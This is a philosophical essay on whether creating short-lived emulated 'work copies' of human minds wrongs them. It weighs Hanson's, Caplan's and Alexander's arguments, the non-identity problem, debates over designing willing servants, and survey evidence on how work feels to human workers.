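Caplan sometimes describes a workforce in terror and sometimes one too docile to need terrorising. He argues that docile slaves are more profitable because the owner doesn't have to spend anything on torturing or scaring them. If so, choosing docile people would reduce the pain in his scenario.

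Hanson replied that employers would give docility such priority only if rebellions were frequent and costly, in which case free workers would have a large advantage. He also said that docility belongs with passivity, which in the standard model of personality goes with agreeableness and low openness but most strongly with neuroticism. Because neurotic people are less productive, he took this as evidence that employers wouldn't favor docile workers. If Caplan is right about whom owners would choose, the link to neuroticism is also worrying for the workers' welfare, because the typical copy would be more anxious and less likely to complain than the calm, cheerful 50-year-old in Hanson's forecast.

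(A reader of Caplan's suggested copying people who actually enjoy servitude. That would remove much of the suffering, though not every objection to making them.)

### Alexander's argument from competition

Alexander begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Later its shareholders are banks that lend only to grow, and its customers are trucks that carry raw materials to other automated firms. Each change makes the company more efficient, but by the end nobody benefits. He calls this the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from his reading of the writer Nick Land. He sees emulations as an early stage of it, in which employers still use people but have begun to remove the parts of them that don't help.

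Leisure would disappear early, and sexual desire might be next, since Hanson's own book suggests that emulations may suppress it with mental tweaks. Alexander adds two further changes, a permanent stimulant and control of the brain's reward centres. Drugs like Adderall already help people focus, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. A software version could act on one region of the brain in a mind with no body to harm, and an employer could reload any worker who went wrong from a backup. A worker whose thoughts strayed would get a higher dose. As for the reward centres, Alexander thinks that questions about workers' leisure would become irrelevant if they controlled their own, but that their condition would be more abject than slavery if the boss had control.

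Yet he doesn't predict that they would suffer. He admits that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day. Near the end, he says one could write off the Ascended Economy as morally neutral, because its workers would either have no conscious thoughts or be permanently blissful.

How bad this is depends on what makes a life go well. A hedonist should welcome a copy that spends its hour in bliss. On a desire theory, the hour also goes well if the copy wants only to finish the task and does so. An objective-list theorist would object that the copy has no friendship or control over its life, and can't even think about whether it would like them. Alexander's objection is closest to the objective-list view, since he defends a range of human values that he is willing to call "provincial and arbitrary".

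### Hanson's defence of the wandering mind

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson accuses Alexander of having too little respect for how human minds work. Mental habits evolved because they helped people compete, so it usually makes more sense to adapt them to a new job than to remove them. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one would miss. People who pay attention to colleagues and office politics often do better than those who only do their tasks, and love and sex help hold relationships together. Hanson points out that Alexander himself wrote long, careful essays while working full-time in psychiatry, and doubts that he would get more done overall on drugs that made him forget sex and stopped his mind wandering.

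Hanson's defence is convincing for someone with a career. But copies that last about an hour do most of the work in his economy, and a copy that is balancing a set of accounts doesn't need office politics, romance or the ability to spot an opportunity that will pay off next year. If employers could switch these things off for an hour, they could do so in the copies and leave the original line unchanged. The defence is therefore rather weak for most of the workforce, except where the hour's task itself needs imagination.

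Whether competition would make work copies' lives bad depends largely on how far engineers could alter a mind. Hanson expects only minor tweaks. Alexander thinks experiments would move quickly, because researchers could run randomised trials on thousands of identical subjects and reload any who came to harm. A commenter under Hanson's reply argued that the potential profits would lead many people to look for such changes. If someone found a way to run the same worker on 10% less processing power and charged 5% of her wages for it, employers would have good reason to switch, and the inventor could collect a share of a whole industry's pay. Hanson claims only that thoughtless workers wouldn't be the most productive early on, and he offers no assurances about the long term.

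### Would the most efficient work be fun?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the competition argument in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He thinks it is a mistake to judge an emulated worker's happiness by imagining ourselves in her place, because her mood would be easy to adjust with the software equivalent of drugs or surgery. In an unregulated market, the owners of capital would adjust it, so her happiness would depend on which mood got the most work out of her.

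Most people today describe themselves as fairly happy, but Bostrom thinks this is weak evidence that competition would keep emulations happy, because a mood that helped hunter-gatherers might not help a modified emulation. Cheerfulness may have spread partly because it signaled that a person was healthy and well liked. Employers with no use for that signal might have no use for cheerfulness. In many jobs, an anxious determination to avoid mistakes might get more done. Bostrom imagines a worker running flat out on a steep treadmill whose next break, decades away, will also be her death. He claims only that nobody knows enough to rule this out, and he grants that one could tell a happier story too.

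Wages near subsistence make the question more pressing, because small differences in output become large differences in profit. Suppose a cheerful copy costs 100 to run and produces 110, while an anxious copy of the same person produces 2% more, or 112.2, at the same cost. The surplus over running cost rises by 22%, from 10 to 12.2. If the cheerful copy produced only 101, the same 2% would roughly triple the surplus, and an employer who chose the cheerful copy would give up most of the possible profit.

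But the same calculation would lead even the greediest employer to prefer cheerful copies if they produced 2% more. Bostrom's argument shows that competition wouldn't protect enjoyment for its own sake. Whether competition would destroy enjoyment depends on how mood affects output, which researchers can study in ordinary workers.

He also worries that consciousness might disappear. Emulations could gradually hand over their thinking to standard software modules, until the economy was full of technical marvels and nobody was conscious to enjoy them. Its workers would have no experiences, so their lives couldn't be bad for them. Work copies in Hanson's sense are still whole human minds, so this worry is about what might replace them.

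### Which predictions separate the two sides

Hanson groups Caplan with Alexander, since both expect competition to drift towards something terrible unless moral feelings or other lucky circumstances hold it back. In another post, *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says that he and Caplan both expect a competitive market to search for the combination of person, mental tweaks, training and working habits that is most productive per subjective minute, though they disagree about what it would find.

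Caplan expects competition to select obedient workers. Hanson says Caplan thinks emulations would never disagree with each other or need to make excuses, and that only disappointing their masters would upset them. Hanson himself expects emulations to have ambitions and friendships, and to grumble and argue like other staff. He asked Caplan to name any workers, past or present, who were both robot-like and unusually productive. Caplan's example of nuclear scientists under Stalin isn't an obvious answer, because Stalin didn't choose them for lacking personality, even if fear affected how they behaved.

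The clearest test of Caplan's argument would be to study complex work done by people who can't leave. He predicts that threats would raise their output over the long run, and Hanson predicts that mixed control or debt would raise it at least as much. A test of Alexander's argument would compare unaltered copies of one person with copies made unable to think about anything but the task, giving both the same hour-long task. If the altered copies did better only on routine tasks, Hanson could still be right about surgeons and lawyers, but copies that process forms would face a serious risk of being altered this way.

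## The view that a life worth living does not justify making the worker

Hanson, Caplan and Alexander mostly disagree about how an emulated worker's life would go. Suppose Hanson is right, and a copy of the plumber enjoys the two hours it spends on a burst pipe. Some philosophers would still object to making the copy, because they think you can wrong a person by creating her even if she is glad to exist.

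### Kavka's slave child

In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have no plans to have children. Slavery is legal where they live, and they agree to produce a child and sell it as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the sale the child would not exist. Kavka thought the couple acted wrongly, and most people agree.

It is surprisingly hard to say what they did wrong. The obvious answer is that they harmed the child, but there is an argument that they didn't:

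1. An act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. Without the sale, this child would not have existed.
3. A life worth living is no worse for the child than never existing.
4. The sale makes nobody else worse off.
5. So the couple did nothing wrong.

Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the first step to the intuition that a bad act must be bad for someone. The second step relies on what Kavka called the "precariousness" of existence. Almost any change in what your parents did before your conception would have led to a different child or to none, so they couldn't have improved your life that way. Adding up welfare doesn't show that the sale is wrong either, because the sale adds a life with more good than bad in it and pleases both the couple and the buyer.

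Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, rejects the first step, arguing that an act can be wrong without harming anyone. For example, a husband shouldn't secretly change his wife's restaurant order because he thinks she ought to eat something healthier, even if she ends up no worse off. But the wife exists and has already ordered, whereas the child hasn't made any choice for the couple to override, so the example doesn't show how they wronged the child.

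Kavka answered by extending Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means, so that it also forbids creating them merely as means. The couple broke the extended principle because they created a person only to get the money. Kavka also thought there was something morally undesirable about "restricted" lives, which may be worth living but lack much of what generally makes human lives valuable.

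Bales uses an account by the philosopher Doran Smolkin, on which the child herself has a complaint. Roughly, you wrong someone by creating her if her life will lack a central good that people need to flourish, such as autonomy.

Both accounts could condemn too much. Many peasant parents must have wanted help on the farm, but most presumably loved the child as well, so whether Kavka's rule condemns them depends largely on the word "merely". Smolkin's account might seem to imply that slaves wrong their own children by having them. Bales replies that people have a strong right to have a family. An employer who wants a pipe fixed can't claim a similar right. Bales also suspects that creators do wrong only if they are responsible for what the life lacks.

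### How closely a work copy fits

A work copy fits Kavka's case fairly well. An employer creates it for its labour, it wouldn't exist otherwise, and we are assuming its life is worth living. Unlike the child, it begins as an adult who remembers agreeing to the job, and nobody owns it unless the law allows slavery.

The non-identity argument is weaker for a copy. Bales accepts that an AI without the desire to serve would have such a different psychology that it would presumably be a different being. But an employer who wants a plumber could start the same saved file beside a burst pipe or on a virtual beach, and the copy would begin with exactly the same memories and character. If the copy at the pipe could have been the one on the beach, it is worse off than it might have been, and the ordinary complaint about harm applies. Someone could insist that these would be two different copies, but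 they couldn't cite a difference in initial psychology as evidence.

The argument also doesn't excuse what an employer does once the copy is running. If he ends it on the hour, that same copy loses its six minutes of rest. He isn't excused by the fact that he would never have made the copy if he had to pay for rest. That fact only reflects what he was willing to pay, and the couple could likewise say that they would never have had their child if they had to keep it. The break would also cost little, since a copy that earned 10% more than its running cost and kept its wages could pay for it with an hour's work.

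The copy also does not owe the employer gratitude that cancels the copy's claims. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that creators have extra duties to the beings they create.

### The dispute over willing servants

Most philosophical work on creating people for jobs concerns artificial beings designed from scratch. *The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen 2007) defended designing robots that want to serve, against what Petersen saw as a consensus that they would be slaves. His later chapter, *Designing People to Serve*, imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can build a person with any inborn desires. He starts with a button that makes an ordinary human baby, then moves on to people who love sculpture, helping others, and finally doing laundry. At each stage he asks what has changed that could make pressing the button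 wrong, and he finds no convincing answer.

Mark Walker objects on the grounds of autonomy, by which he means the ability to choose and carry out a life plan of your own. He imagines a robot nanny whose highest goal is to look after your children. Its makers have chosen its plan for it, so he calls it a "happy slave". Petersen replies that nobody chooses the desires they are born with. If evolution produced people who loved mathematics as much as we love food, he argues, we would consider them free, and we should say the same of a molecule-for-molecule duplicate built by a machine. He also assumes that his servants could reflect on their desires and might reason themselves out of them, and he says it would be wrong to force one that did so to carry on.

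A Kantian argument in Epoché Magazine (2024) holds that nobody may create people only to serve, because a person has a right not to be used as a mere means. Petersen answers that the launderer is pursuing its own ends too, so its employer isn't using it as a *mere* means. This is a decent defence of employing the launderer once it exists, but it doesn't fully answer Kavka, whose rule also covers the reasons for creating it. A manufacturer might have given the launderer its love of laundry only because that was cheaper than paying wages.

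Petersen also considers the complaint that a life of laundry would be unfulfilling. He grants that it may be better to make a sculptor than a launderer if you can make only one. But if you can make both, he argues, the launderer is one more worthwhile life. If it is wrong to add a worthwhile life because better ones are possible, most people and animals shouldn't have offspring. The argument is good, but it shows only that a modest life is no objection to creating someone, and the creator's purpose could still be an objection.

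Bartek Chomanski allows that such servants might be autonomous and that making them might do more good than harm. He objects that their makers are too ready to arrange another person's choices to suit themselves, an attitude that Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, summarises as the vice of manipulativeness. A defender can reply that this criticises the makers' character but doesn't give the servant anything to complain about.

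In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) worry most about servants who would cheerfully die for their makers' convenience. They think anyone who makes beings with human moral standing should give them a proper sense of their own worth. Schwitzgebel imagines someone creating a being with a human-like mind and lifespan, which then destroys itself to test the temperature of a can of soda. He thinks this would be an affront to its dignity even if it were delighted to do it. His main argument is that it would be odd to think every person's worth deserves recognition except your own. He admits that classical utilitarians, who count only pleasure and suffering, will probably disagree.

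Schwitzgebel accepts that a person can respect herself and still choose humble work, and he describes a man who has happily cleaned up a university cafeteria since the 1980s. But that man is serving his own interests, could leave if the job stopped suiting him, and had a childhood in which to work out what he cared about. Schwitzgebel and Garza think designed beings should have a similar period before they commit themselves to washing dishes.

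Bales gives the most detailed argument. The willing servants he describes enjoy serving, want nothing unrelated to it, and can leave whenever they like. He assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's relations with others and on how she came to have her desires. Every desire of a willing servant follows from someone else's. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean floor, and its makers gave it that desire for their own benefit. Bales compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife wholly devoted to her husband's preferences, and notes that even she has some independent desires.

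To show that history matters, he borrows a case from Alfred Mele, in which a dean hypnotises Beth, a relaxed academic, until her mind is just like that of Ann, her hard-working colleague. Only Ann seems autonomous. But the dean overwrote Beth's earlier values, and a new servant has no earlier values to lose. Petersen suspects that cases like Beth's mislead us about designed people. Bales can answer that it is still disrespectful to design a new person's whole will to serve your own wants. This answer seems to me neither true by definition nor obviously wrong, and it is persuasive mainly to readers who already accept his relational view of autonomy.

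Neither author is certain. Petersen admits that he sometimes feels "there is something ethically fishy here", and Bales says that he may be wrong to condemn such servitude.

### Selecting a worker instead of designing one

Much of this applies less well to an emulation. The plumber wants to see her husband and finish her novel, so she isn't a willing servant in Bales' sense. Bales makes a similar point about Labradors, which were bred to enjoy fetching but have plenty of desires of their own. The plumber also had the free upbringing that Schwitzgebel and Garza ask for. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The ethics of designing people* (2019) discusses Maciej Musiał's objection that designing a person makes her a product and compromises her autonomy and equality, but nobody designed the plumber.

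An employer did select her, though. The philosopher Elliott Sober points out that if a school admits only children who can read, its policy explains why everyone in the class can read, but not why any particular child can. Similarly, an employer who picks the keenest of a thousand plumbers didn't cause her keenness. But the schoolchildren existed before the school chose them, whereas the copy exists, with those desires, because they suit the employer. Chomanski's objection therefore carries over quite well, particularly if the employer chose her because she was the least likely to refuse. If he also adjusts her mind to make her keener, he has started designing her, and Bales' objection becomes stronger with each change.

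The plumber's free upbringing doesn't fully settle the matter either, because deciding to become a plumber is different from deciding to exist for two hours and then end, and the upbringing helped only with the first decision. Whether a copy that accepts such a short existence lacks self-respect depends largely on whether it is right to regard the original line as itself.

Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that, while these questions remain open, we avoid doing anything heinous by the standards of any reasonable moral theory with substantial support among thoughtful theorists. They think this is practical because creating such beings is likely to be optional. An employer whose competitors were already using work copies would feel pressure to do the same, but a law that applied to all of them would remove much of that pressure.

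### When contentment is poor evidence

Philosophers who study *adaptive preferences* have explained why the workers' contentment, which employers could also cite, may be weak evidence in the employers' favor. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, examines how a person's wants can shrink, without her noticing, to fit what she can get. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to want what you have. If someone keeps a preference when she is free to do otherwise, that is a good sign that it hasn't shrunk in this way.

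The economist Amartya Sen often cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% described their health as ill or indifferent. Only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. Sen concluded that people can get so used to deprivation that their own reports no longer reveal it. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), therefore judges lives partly by a list of things people should be able to do and be, including being healthy, forming relationships and having some control over their surroundings. She doesn't think all adaptation is bad. For example, children who want to fly like birds are probably better off when they give up the idea.

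How much this matters depends on what makes a life good. A hedonist has no objection to contentment that came from adaptation, provided the worker feels it and isn't just reporting it. A desire theorist has more reason to worry, because the worker might want much more if she thought she could have it. On an objective-list theory, she could be missing something important even if she would never want it.

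An emulation's love of work needn't be adaptive in Elster's sense, since she may have worked 80 hours a week as a rich human who could have retired. Decades near subsistence might still shrink her other wants. Selection also limits what her contentment can show. If an employer tries a thousand candidates and makes ten thousand copies of the one who doesn't mind losing her evenings, the copies' satisfaction reflects only one person's opinion.

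Emulation would make it easy to test whether work copies' contentment is an adaptation to having no alternative. An employer could make a hundred copies, guarantee each of them a comfortable retirement, and only then offer them the job. If 95 took it, their contentment would be hard to dismiss as adaptation. If 60 chose to retire instead, the contentment of ordinary work copies would probably owe a lot to not having that option.

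### Agreeing before the copy exists

Unlike Kavka's child and Petersen's launderer, a work copy remembers agreeing to the job, perhaps only a minute ago. This is a real advantage, because the person who agreed had the copy's exact values and knew the terms. But the copy may have pictured itself going home when it agreed, and then woken up as the one who has to do the job.

Whether the promise binds the copy depends partly on whether the copy and the original are the same person. If they aren't, the original had no more authority to promise the copy's labour than a woman has to sign her sister up for a job. If they are, the copy has a reason to keep its word. Even then, an employer couldn't force it to keep the promise. British and American courts may make an employee who breaks a contract pay damages, but they generally won't order her back to work. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty*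 that freedom doesn't include the right to sell oneself into slavery.

The bargain also differs from an ordinary job because the copy does the work but the original line may collect the wage. A person who regrets agreeing to a shift at least gets paid for it.

Another problem is how well informed the agreement is. Hanson's plumber remembers a life of leisure, but of the thousand copies who remember agreeing that morning, 999 won't get an evening, and they have no memory of what that is like. An employer who took consent seriously could show the plumber interviews with earlier copies in their last ten minutes. Care would be needed, since every copy would inherit a careless or misinformed yes.

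### A right to stop

If a copy could stop at any time, her employer would no longer have to rely on what the original said beforehand. Petersen would insist on this right to stop. The servants Bales describes already have it, but he still objects because their makers have ensured they will never want to use it. An emulation would sometimes want to stop, so the right is worth more to her.

How much a copy gains by stopping work depends on what happens to it afterwards. In the earlier example, the copy's hour was worth +30 in total, but it felt bad for the last 20 minutes. If it stopped before then and its employer ended it, its life would be worth +40. If it could rest for those 20 minutes at +1 a minute, the total would be +60. A copy whose only alternative is being ended might also keep working while miserable, out of fear. Its decision to stay would show only that it prefers the work to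 being ended.

But if copies that stop early get to retire and copies that finish the job don't, any copy that wants to go on living should stop immediately, so the employer would have to offer both the same terms. Permanently retiring every copy would be expensive, even at a thousandth of working speed. The plumber's thousand copies work a total of 2,000 hours a day, enough to keep about 83 machines busy around the clock if each machine runs one copy at a time. Each day's 999 retired copies would permanently take up about one more machine, so within three months retired copies would be using as much hardware as the workers. A fixed period of rest for every copy, whether or not it had finished the pipe, would cost far less, but the copy would still face an ending it might not want.

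## How hard work feels to the people who do it

The more a copy dislikes its work, the more it may need a right to stop. Nobody can yet ask an emulation how work feels, but researchers have asked tens of thousands of human workers, and they usually find that people feel worse at work than almost anywhere else. Even if the same is true of work copies, most of their working hours could still be good.

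### Feelings during the working day

When people look back on an experience, they mostly remember its most intense moments and its end, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. Researchers who want to know how the hours themselves felt therefore try to collect reports while the feeling is fresh.

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues asked 909 employed women to divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they had felt in each (*A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience*, 2004). Work ranked second from last for positive feelings such as enjoyment and friendliness, just above commuting, and highest for negative ones such as frustration and worry. The women rated time with the boss particularly low and time with other colleagues much higher. Each woman described only one day, from memory. When Krueger and Schkade (2008) questioned the same people twice, two weeks apart,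 the correlations between their two sets of ratings averaged only 0.45 to 0.65. One day's ratings are therefore a rough guide to how any one woman usually feels, but the average across all 909 is much more reliable.

Bryson and MacKerron (2013), in *Are You Happy While You Work?*, relied much less on memory. They used Mappiness, a phone app that rang at random moments and asked people to rate how happy and how relaxed they felt, on sliders from "not at all" to "extremely", and then to tick what they were doing from a list of 40 activities. Between August 2010 and September 2011, 20,946 British workers sent in 1.3 million answers, or about 63 each. With that many answers, Bryson and MacKerron could compare each worker's feelings at different times, so the results can't just reflect gloomy people working more.

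Both scales run from 0 to 100. These are some of the estimated effects of doing an activity, compared with not doing it:

| Activity | Happiness | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Intimacy, making love | +14.2 | +12.3 |
| Sport and exercise | +8.1 | +2.3 |
| Watching television | +2.6 | +5.2 |
| Housework | −0.7 | −2.8 |
| Travelling and commuting | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Waiting and queueing | −3.5 | −5.4 |
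| Working | −5.4 | −9.3 |
| Being sick in bed | −20.4 | −14.5 |

Only illness made people less happy than work did. The sample was younger and richer than the British population, but Bryson and MacKerron suspect that this makes work look better than it is, since richer people tend to have better jobs. The results could also make work look worse than it is, because people absorbed in a problem may be less likely to answer their phones than people who are bored.

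In *Back to Edgeworth?*, Krekel and MacKerron (2023) later used eight years of answers from 30,936 users of the same app to estimate how each activity and a person's income affect happiness. They then calculated how much money would make up for an hour of each activity and compared that with the average for everything else people do. Their summary, *Using people's feelings to value time*, values an hour of work at −£8.40 and an hour of exercise at +£11.70. They also suggest valuing one extra point of happiness for one hour, on a scale of 0 to 10, at £20. At that rate, an hour of work lowers happiness by 0.42 points, or about 4 on the 100-point scale, which is close to the earlier result.

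The minus sign means that people would on average be happier spending the hour on something else, not that an hour of work is worse than nothing. Human workers are paid for the difference, but an emulation living near subsistence gets little beyond the hardware that keeps it running.

### Why a low rank is not the same as a bad hour

An activity can rank near the bottom of a list of 40 even if people enjoy all of them. In Bryson and MacKerron's data, workers' happiness averaged about 69 when they weren't working and about 61 when they were, both well above the middle of the slider. But the slider doesn't mark a neutral level, and a person who answers "not at all happy" might be miserable or feel nothing much.

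The gap also depends on a person's life outside work. Being at work lowered happiness by 2.65 points more for people in relationships than for single people. Bryson and MacKerron suggest that couples may enjoy their time outside work more. If so, being in a relationship widens the gap without changing how an hour of work feels.

The women in the 2004 study rated positive and negative feelings separately. During work, their positive feelings averaged about 3.6 on a scale of 0 to 6, and their negative feelings about 1. Some of the same researchers later devised the U-index, which counts an episode as unpleasant if its strongest feeling is a negative one. By that measure, roughly a fifth of the women's working time was unpleasant. This is fairly encouraging, but the list of negative feelings covered anger, worry, frustration, sadness, and feeling hassled or criticised, and left out boredom.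 A copy could be bored by an hour of checking invoices without having any of the feelings on the list.

A more direct test is to ask people which moments they would rather not have. The psychologists Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene did this in an unpublished survey of 8,500 people. The philosopher William MacAskill describes the survey in *What We Owe the Future*, quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *The surprising benefit of learning to resist the urge to skip*. At random times, participants said what they were doing and whether they would skip to the end of it if this had no bad consequences. The task would still get done, but they wouldn't experience doing it.

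The participants would have skipped 40% of their lives. Their bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60% of their good ones, and for more than a tenth of them the bad outweighed the good. They were wealthier and better educated than average. The 40% covers all activities, so it could include most of their working time or little of it.

People may skip moments they don't dislike. A parent might skip the last hour in the office to get home to her children, even if it is pleasant. Survey respondents were asked to imagine that skipping had no consequences, but it is hard to stop looking forward to the evening. If people often answer this way, 40% is too high an estimate of the time they spend below the neutral level.

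### A day with twelve hours of work

Even if work feels bad, a life that is mostly work can be worth living if the rest of the day is good enough. Take an original line that is awake for 16 hours and works for 12 of them. If each hour of work is worth −1, work costs it 12 points a day, and its four hours of leisure must average +3 to make up for it. In general, if an hour of work has welfare *w* and an hour of leisure has welfare *l*, the day is worth having when

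$$12w + 4l > 0$$

If work is positive at all, even at +0.1, the leisure only has to be neutral.

The wage matters a lot here. If an emulation earned 10% above subsistence and spent the extra on time off, its leisure would have to average only +2.1. At 50% above subsistence, +1 would be enough. (A work copy that never gets any leisure has nothing to set against a bad hour.)

The Mappiness averages give a rough idea of what these conditions mean in practice. Suppose that an hour of work scores 61 and an hour of leisure 69, as they did for Bryson and MacKerron's workers, and that each point above or below the neutral level counts as one unit of welfare. The totals then depend on where the neutral level is:

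| Neutral level on the slider | 8 hours of work, 8 of leisure | 12 hours of work, 4 of leisure | One hour of work only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +80 | +48 | +1 |
| 62 | +48 | +16 | −1 |
| 64 | +16 | −16 | −3 |
| 66 | −16 | −48 | −5 |

The ordinary day is worth having if the neutral level is below 65, the 12-hour day if it is below 63, and the hour with no leisure if it is below 61. So anyone who thinks that an ordinary working day is good and a work copy's hour is bad has to place the neutral level between 61 and 65 on the scale of 100, at least if an emulation's work feels like the average British worker's.

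I put little weight on the band's narrowness, because the neutral level could easily be near the band. If people would really skip 40% of their moments, those moments fall below neutral, and the neutral level isn't far below their typical score. The table also gives the twelfth hour of work the same score as the first. In the app data, work after 6pm on weekdays lowered happiness by a further 2.6 points, and work at weekends by a further 2.4. If the last four hours of the long day score 58 instead of 61, the day breaks even at a neutral level of 62.25 instead of 63.

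The skipping survey also gives a rough estimate of how many skippable hours a day can contain and still be worth having. If 40% of people's time cancels nearly 60% of the good in the other 60%, an hour they would skip is on average about 0.9 times as bad as an hour they would keep is good. A 16-hour day then breaks even when the worker would skip about 8.4 hours of it. If 12 of those 16 hours are work and the 4 hours of leisure are all good, the worker could want to skip up to 70% of the work. For a copy that does nothing but work, the limit is 53% of its time. These limits are lower if the hardest hours of a long day are worse than the moments ordinary people want to skip.

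### What makes an hour of work better or worse

These averages combine many kinds of work, and an employer of emulations would have some control over working conditions. Bryson and MacKerron estimated that working at a workplace lowered happiness by 6.5 points, and working at home by only 2.9. An emulation could work in a virtual home with no commute, but people may fare better at home partly because they have some freedom there.

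People were also about 6 points happier working with friends than working alone, but no happier working with colleagues than alone. The app didn't distinguish bosses from other colleagues, and their effects may have cancelled out. Copying whole teams would therefore help most if the members like each other. Of the ten activities that people most often combined with work, only chatting made them about as happy as they were when not working, but an employer who pays for hardware by the minute might want to cut it to save money.

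Most of the unhappiness at work coincided with feeling less relaxed. When Bryson and MacKerron compared moments at which people were equally relaxed, the loss of happiness from working fell to 0.8 points, about a tenth of the raw gap. LSE's *Are you happy while you work?*, a summary of the study, still concludes that work "really is a disutility", as economists have traditionally assumed. I find the small size of the remaining loss more interesting. If tension causes most of the loss, a calm person with a manageable task might lose hardly any happiness by working. However, being relaxed may be part of feeling happy, in which case holding it constant hides the loss without explaining it.

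The most favourable evidence about work concerns absorption. In *Optimal Experience in Work and Leisure*, Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989) gave pagers to 78 adult workers for a week and asked about their experience at random times. They counted people as being in "flow" when the challenge of an activity and their own skill were both above their personal average. People were in flow in more than half of the reports from work and in fewer than a fifth of those from leisure. Most aspects of how they felt depended more on whether they were in flow than on whether they were working. But they were less motivated to do their current activity when it was work than when it was leisure.

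Perhaps people underrate work because they think of it as something they have to do. But the definition also favours work, because most people's jobs are more demanding than an evening on the sofa. Working hours will often be above a person's average for challenge, and being challenging doesn't by itself make them pleasant. The study is better evidence that hard work can feel good if the task fits the worker. A company that gives the same task to thousands of copies could test the fit on the first few and adjust the task before making the rest.

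### Long hours, by choice and by compulsion

In his case for happy workaholics, Hanson doesn't distinguish between two kinds of people who work long hours. Psychologists usually reserve *workaholism* for people who feel an inner pressure to work, think about it constantly and feel guilty when they stop. They use *engagement* for people who are energetic, dedicated and absorbed in the work itself.

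*All Work and No Play?* (Clark, Michel and colleagues, 2016) pooled the research on compulsive workers and found that workaholism went with burnout, stress, conflict between work and family, and worse health. It was also linked to perfectionism but generally not to conscientiousness, one of the traits that Hanson expects in a typical emulation. A second meta-analysis, by Di Stefano and Gaudiino (2019), found that workaholism and engagement overlap mainly in how absorbed people become in their work. Most of the studies in both reviews gave people a questionnaire only once, so they can't establish whether compulsive work makes people unhappy or unhappy people turn to work.

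Using daily records, Bakker and colleagues (2012) found that people had lower well-being on days when they did work tasks at home in the evening, and that this link was stronger for those who scored high on workaholism.

Researchers rarely observe what happens when hours change and pay doesn't. Fan, Schor and colleagues (2025) did so in a study of four-day weeks among 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries. After six months the employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better health, while staff at a dozen comparison companies showed no similar gains. Better sleep and less fatigue accounted for part of the improvement. The organisations had volunteered and everyone knew the purpose of the trial, which probably inflated the results. The study also compared ordinary weeks with slightly shorter ones, so it gives no direct estimate for a week of 72 or 84 hours.

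A work copy would escape some of this, because it starts rested and ends before it is exhausted. But the employer then has one less reason to prefer an engaged worker to a compulsive one. A firm that hires a compulsive human may lose her to burnout after a few years. If it copies her on a good morning and ends each copy after an hour, no copy lasts long enough to burn out, and the firm can keep using the same saved file. Any pressure a copy feels during that hour then hurts the firm only if it lowers the copy's output.

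### Do happy workers get more done?

If happiness raises output, even a selfish employer has a reason to care how work feels to the worker. *Happiness and Productivity* (Oswald, Proto and Sgroi, 2015) tested whether it does in a set of experiments with more than 700 people. Participants had ten minutes to add up as many sets of two-digit numbers as they could, and earned money for each correct answer. Those who first watched a comedy clip got about 12% more done, but only if the clip made them happier. In another experiment, people who had recently had a bereavement or serious illness in the family were less happy and scored lower.

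In *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (2024), Bellet, De Neve and Ward studied the question in a real workplace. About 1,800 sales staff at the call centres of BT, a British telecoms company, rated their happiness each week for six months. Staff might sell more because they are happy, or be happy because they have sold more, so the economists used the weather to separate the two effects. Gloomy weather lowered people's mood more in buildings where they could see it through the windows, and it was largely unrelated to the customers, who called from all over the country. Happier staff sold more, mainly because they turned more of their calls into sales. The University of Oxford publicised the result as a 13% productivity gain.

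Gains of this size would matter a great deal to employers with thin margins. If a copy costs 100 to run and produces output worth 110, 12% more output would raise the surplus from 10 to 23.2.

But neither study compared happy workers with frightened ones, the comparison Caplan's argument depends on, or with the anxious perfectionists who worry Bostrom. Ten minutes of addition is fairly close to a work copy's task. Selling by phone is less so, because it depends on sounding friendly, and a copy that processes forms doesn't deal with customers. In the experiments, the mood that raised output came from a comedy clip, not from the work. An employer could show the plumber a funny clip just before saving her, so that a thousand copies started work amused after a single viewing. This would be a small kindness to the copies, but it wouldn't make the work itself more interesting.

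Some evidence also concerns people's temperament rather than their passing moods. Diener and colleagues (2002) found that students who described themselves as cheerful when they entered college were earning more 16 years later, even after taking their parents' income into account. Their later success can't have caused the cheerfulness, because the cheerfulness came first. This gives some support to Hanson's claim that productive people are happier, and to the hope that their copies would be too. However, income isn't the same as output, and cheerful people may earn more partly because others like working with them.

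### What poverty does to people's feelings

In most income surveys, people with less money report feeling worse. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans. Their moment-to-moment feelings and their overall judgement of their lives both rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so halving income went with about the same loss of well-being at high and low incomes. In the Gallup figures plotted by Our World in Data, satisfaction with living standards also rises smoothly with a country's average income, with no sudden improvement at any poverty line. In the *World Happiness Report 2025*, people in Sierra Leone rated their lives at about 3 out of 10, and people in Finland at 7.7.

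We can't reliably predict how an emulation would feel by extending Killingsworth's line down to an emulation's wage. Low income in these surveys often means debt, illness or hunger, and nobody knows how much of its effect would remain without them.

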